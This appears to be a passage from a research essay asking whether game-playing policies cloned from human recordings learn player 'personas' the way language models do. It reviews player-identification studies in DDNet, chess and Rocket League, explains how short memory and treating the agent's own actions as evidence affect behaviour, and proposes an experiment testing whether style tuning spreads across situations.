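A language model can infer who is speaking from many pages of earlier text, whereas the Bleeding Edge policy sees about three seconds of play. The best available evidence on whether such a short window is enough comes from DDNet, a two-dimensional platform game in which players swing from a grappling hook.

*PlayerEmbed* (Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on the raw inputs of 1,000 DDNet players. From 20 seconds of play in a new session, the network identified the right player 79% of the time. It could also identify players who were absent from its training data, by comparing new play with an average of each candidate's play from other sessions. It was right about these players 62% of the time with 2,000 candidates. With two minutes of play, the two figures rose to 95% and 88%.

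Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely players takes 6.9 nats of information, and 20 seconds of play evidently contains most of that. If the information accumulated at a constant rate, three seconds would contain about one nat, enough to narrow 1,000 players to roughly 370. The first few seconds probably contribute more than later ones, which partly repeat the same information. So three seconds may be enough to tell an expert from a beginner, though not to identify an individual.

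This estimate is generous to the Bleeding Edge policy, because Schneider and colleagues recorded every key press and cursor movement 50 times a second, while the policy sees small images ten times a second. DDNet players may also be identifiable partly by their equipment or settings. Four small groups of players stood out clearly in the results, and each used a modified version of the game, two apparently for cheating.

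A short memory probably harms a policy's ability to stay in character more than its ability to recognize a character. Suppose that half the players always retreat when outnumbered and the other half never do, and that each match has ten fights in which the player is outnumbered. A policy that remembers the whole match can copy either kind of player, so it will retreat in all ten fights in about half of its matches. A policy that remembers only the last three seconds has to choose again in each fight if nothing in those seconds shows which kind of player it has been copying. It will then retreat in all ten fights in only about one match in 1,000. Its overall retreat rate is still 50%, as in the recordings, but in almost every match it retreats from some fights and not others, which none of the recorded players did.

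Language models routinely adopt a character from the opening of a conversation and keep it to the end. The policy's memory is too short for that, but tuning can get around this limit by changing the weights until the policy always retreats.

### Being in a position to act in character

A language model can adopt a new persona in its next sentence, but a game agent often has to reach a particular place before it can show the selected behavior. This is why the Bleeding Edge agent's preference for the right jumppad depended on its spawn point. Even a policy with all its weight on the desired kind of player in the mixture formula can act like that player only as far as the situation x allows. For example, a chess policy asked for the Sicilian Defense can play it only as Black, and only if White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares.

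The policy's ability also limits selecting behavior from play data. Badanin measured how much the policy's rating changed when prompted to attack at all costs and sacrifice material. A large drop might mean that the policy followed the prompt, since reckless attacks lose to an accurate engine, but it might equally mean that the policy was just playing badly. This ambiguity rarely arises when a chatbot plays a villain, because saying villainous things takes no special skill.

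An agent can also reach game states that no player has visited. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step and never recovers. On average, it spends about five steps in such states in a 100-step run and about 370 in a 1,000-step run, so making the run ten times as long multiplies the number of these steps by about 76.

Unfamiliar situations don't always cause this kind of failure. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict particular people's moves. By the thirtieth half-move, only 0.02% of positions had appeared in a model's training data, yet the models still predicted their own player's moves better than general models did. Those positions still came from games between people, whereas an agent that drifts because of its own errors reaches positions that differ more from the recordings. Whether it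 recovers probably depends on how much related play it has learned from, as with the Bleeding Edge agents that hit the wall.

### When an agent's own actions become evidence

A subtler problem is that players know things the recordings don't show. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings that don't show what the expert knew will predict that the expert is equally likely to open either box, and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

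The model has treated its own choice as if an informed person had made it. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent sees afterwards. Learning about θ from a recording of the expert follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor P(a | θ) is there because the expert's choice depended on the hidden fact. An agent that acted without knowing the fact has to leave this factor out. Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for such an action, which they treat as an intervention in the world:

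$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

An invented Minecraft example shows how the error can grow. A cave is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and players who know where it is dig toward it with 90% probability at each step. A cloned agent that doesn't know where the cave is digs left and finds only stone. Each block of stone is half as likely to appear if the cave is on the left as if it is on the right, so after three blocks the probability that the cave is on the left is 11%. If the agent also treated its own three choices as evidence, as though an informed player had made them, it would put the probability at 99% and keep digging left. A neural network that predicts the recorded players well will tend to act as if it made this calculation, though it doesn't do so explicitly.

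The problem disappears when the agent can see everything that guided the expert. The jumppad task probably avoids it, because nothing hidden affects whether a jumppad works. In a full match, players act partly on where they last saw an opponent or what a teammate has just said, and a policy with three seconds of images sees little of this. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a network to treat its own actions as interventions, but the training needs what they call counterfactual error signals. An archive of finished games can't easily supply these, because it doesn't show what an informed player would have done after the agent's own choices.

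When a model plays a persona, treating its own past output as evidence is mostly harmless and often useful. In twenty questions, the chatbot's earlier answers are the only facts about its object, so using them to guide the next answer keeps it consistent. The same is true of a player's style. If caution affects what a player does but not how the game responds, an agent that has retreated twice should become more likely to retreat again. If it ignored its past actions, its style would change from one decision to the next.

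A game agent should treat its past actions as evidence of its playing style but not of what it knows about the game, and a recording doesn't show whether a player pressed a button because of style or knowledge. Language models also mistake their own output for evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are available and then takes its own statement as proof that they are on the menu. But such errors probably matter more in games, where nearly every decision depends on facts about the world.

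### Players have recognizable styles

Still, recordings contain a lot of information about individual players. The strongest evidence comes from Maia, a family of chess models that predict the move a person would make instead of the best move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues fine-tuned a separate Maia model for each of 400 people. To identify who had played a set of 100 games, they tried all 400 models and chose the one that predicted the moves best. This method was right 98% of the time. It was right 99% of the time when they used only moves that reduced the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, so people's mistakes are especially distinctive.

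This approach needed a lot of data. With 5,000 games from one person, the personal model predicted 55.0% of that person's moves, compared with 53.2% for the general model. With 1,000 games, it did worse than the general model, at 49.7% compared with 52.7%.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to 20 games. Their model, Maia4All, starts from a version of Maia that takes a vector for the player's skill level. They trained it further on selected players with long records, about 2,500 games each according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), and gave each player a separate vector. For a new person, another network finds the most similar of these players and averages their vectors. Training then adjusts only this average, using the new person's games. With 20 games, the model predicted 53.2% of the person's moves,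 compared with 51.5% before personalization. Adjusting the whole network gave a slightly worse result with 20 games and a slightly better one with 500, much like the trade-off between goal vectors and full tuning in Minecraft.

This looks a lot like selecting a persona from a small sample, but it depended on the stage with known players. Without that stage, the same 20 games raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The model became easy to steer toward an individual only after Tang and colleagues gave it information about which games belonged to the same person. A language model gets such information throughout pretraining from names, quotation marks and narration, but a policy like the one in Bleeding Edge never receives it.

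*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from chess to Rocket League, a video game in which cars play soccer. In both games, each player is represented by a vector that specifies how to mix a shared set of small network adjustments. The Rocket League policy read the positions and speeds of the cars and the ball, not pixels. The vectors can also be used to generate play, and mixing two players' vectors gives a new style between theirs.

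The table shows how reliably each method identified a player.

| Work | Game | Candidates | Play shown | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | Chess | 400 | 100 games | 98% |
| Tang and colleagues | Chess | 1,100 | About 20 games | 89% |
| Omi and colleagues | Chess | 47,864 | 100 games | 94% |
| Omi and colleagues | Rocket League | 2,000 | 100 games | 87% |
| Schneider and colleagues | DDNet, players new to the network | 2,000 | 2 minutes | 88% |

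Identifying players from their behavior doesn't show that they have personas in the language-model sense. A favorite opening or an unusual mouse setting can identify someone without predicting how that person behaves elsewhere. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues ignored the first 30 half-moves, accuracy with 100 games fell from 98% to 55%, so much of the accuracy came from opening habits. Still, guessing would be right only 0.25% of the time, and nearly all of the remaining positions were new to the models, so something about a player's choices carries over to unfamiliar positions.

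None of these studies shows that a player's habits in one kind of situation predict their habits in another. The chess models trained on every phase of the game. Schneider and colleagues split their training and test data by session, not by map, so a player who returned to a favorite map would have been easier to recognize. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021), which predicted playing styles in two racing games and seven Atari games, assumed that each player has a single style.

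### The cross-situation test

The decisive test is whether tuning a policy toward a style in one situation also changes its play in unrelated ones. This test has been run on language models in work on emergent misalignment, where models were trained on code and then tested in ordinary conversation. No published study appears to have run it on a cloned game agent.

If players who retreat early in fights are no more careful than others when exploring, there is no general trait of caution for a policy to learn, and tuning it to retreat early would not be expected to change how it explores. Suppose instead that 30% of players are cautious. They retreat from 80% of fights and check corners 60% of the time when exploring. Other players do each 20% of the time. Players overall then check corners 32% of the time, and a good base policy should match that rate.

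Researchers would tune this policy on recordings that show retreats but no exploration, then let it explore. If tuning changed only how the agent fights, it would still check about 32% of corners. If the policy treated each retreat as evidence about the kind of player, the rate would rise to 45% after one example and approach 60% after several. A few hundred exploration runs before and after tuning would be enough to distinguish these outcomes.

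The exploration runs before and after tuning would have to start from the same places. Otherwise, a more cautious agent might check more corners only because it had survived to reach different parts of the map. Tuning a second copy of the policy on the same number of fights by randomly chosen players would show how much of the change came from extra training. The researchers would also need to measure basic skill, because tuning could make the agent clumsy and slow, which can look like caution.

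Chess would be an easier place to start, since Badanin has released the base policy and its data. One could tune the policy on the opening moves of players who trade queens early, then give it endgame positions and see whether its choices become more like those players' endgame choices. Here too, the tuned and original policies need to start from the same positions, because an early queen trade affects the rest of the game.

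Existing results offer only weak evidence. ROCKET-2's unrewarded skills were rare after tuning, which suggests narrow effects, but a skill such as blocking with a shield is not a trait like caution. In a policy with three seconds of memory and no information about who is playing, the effects of tuning would most likely spread little beyond the rewarded behavior. A model such as Maia4All, which has learned to tell players apart, would be more likely to show broad effects. Testing both kinds of model on the same game would show whether the difference comes from play data itself or from the missing player labels.
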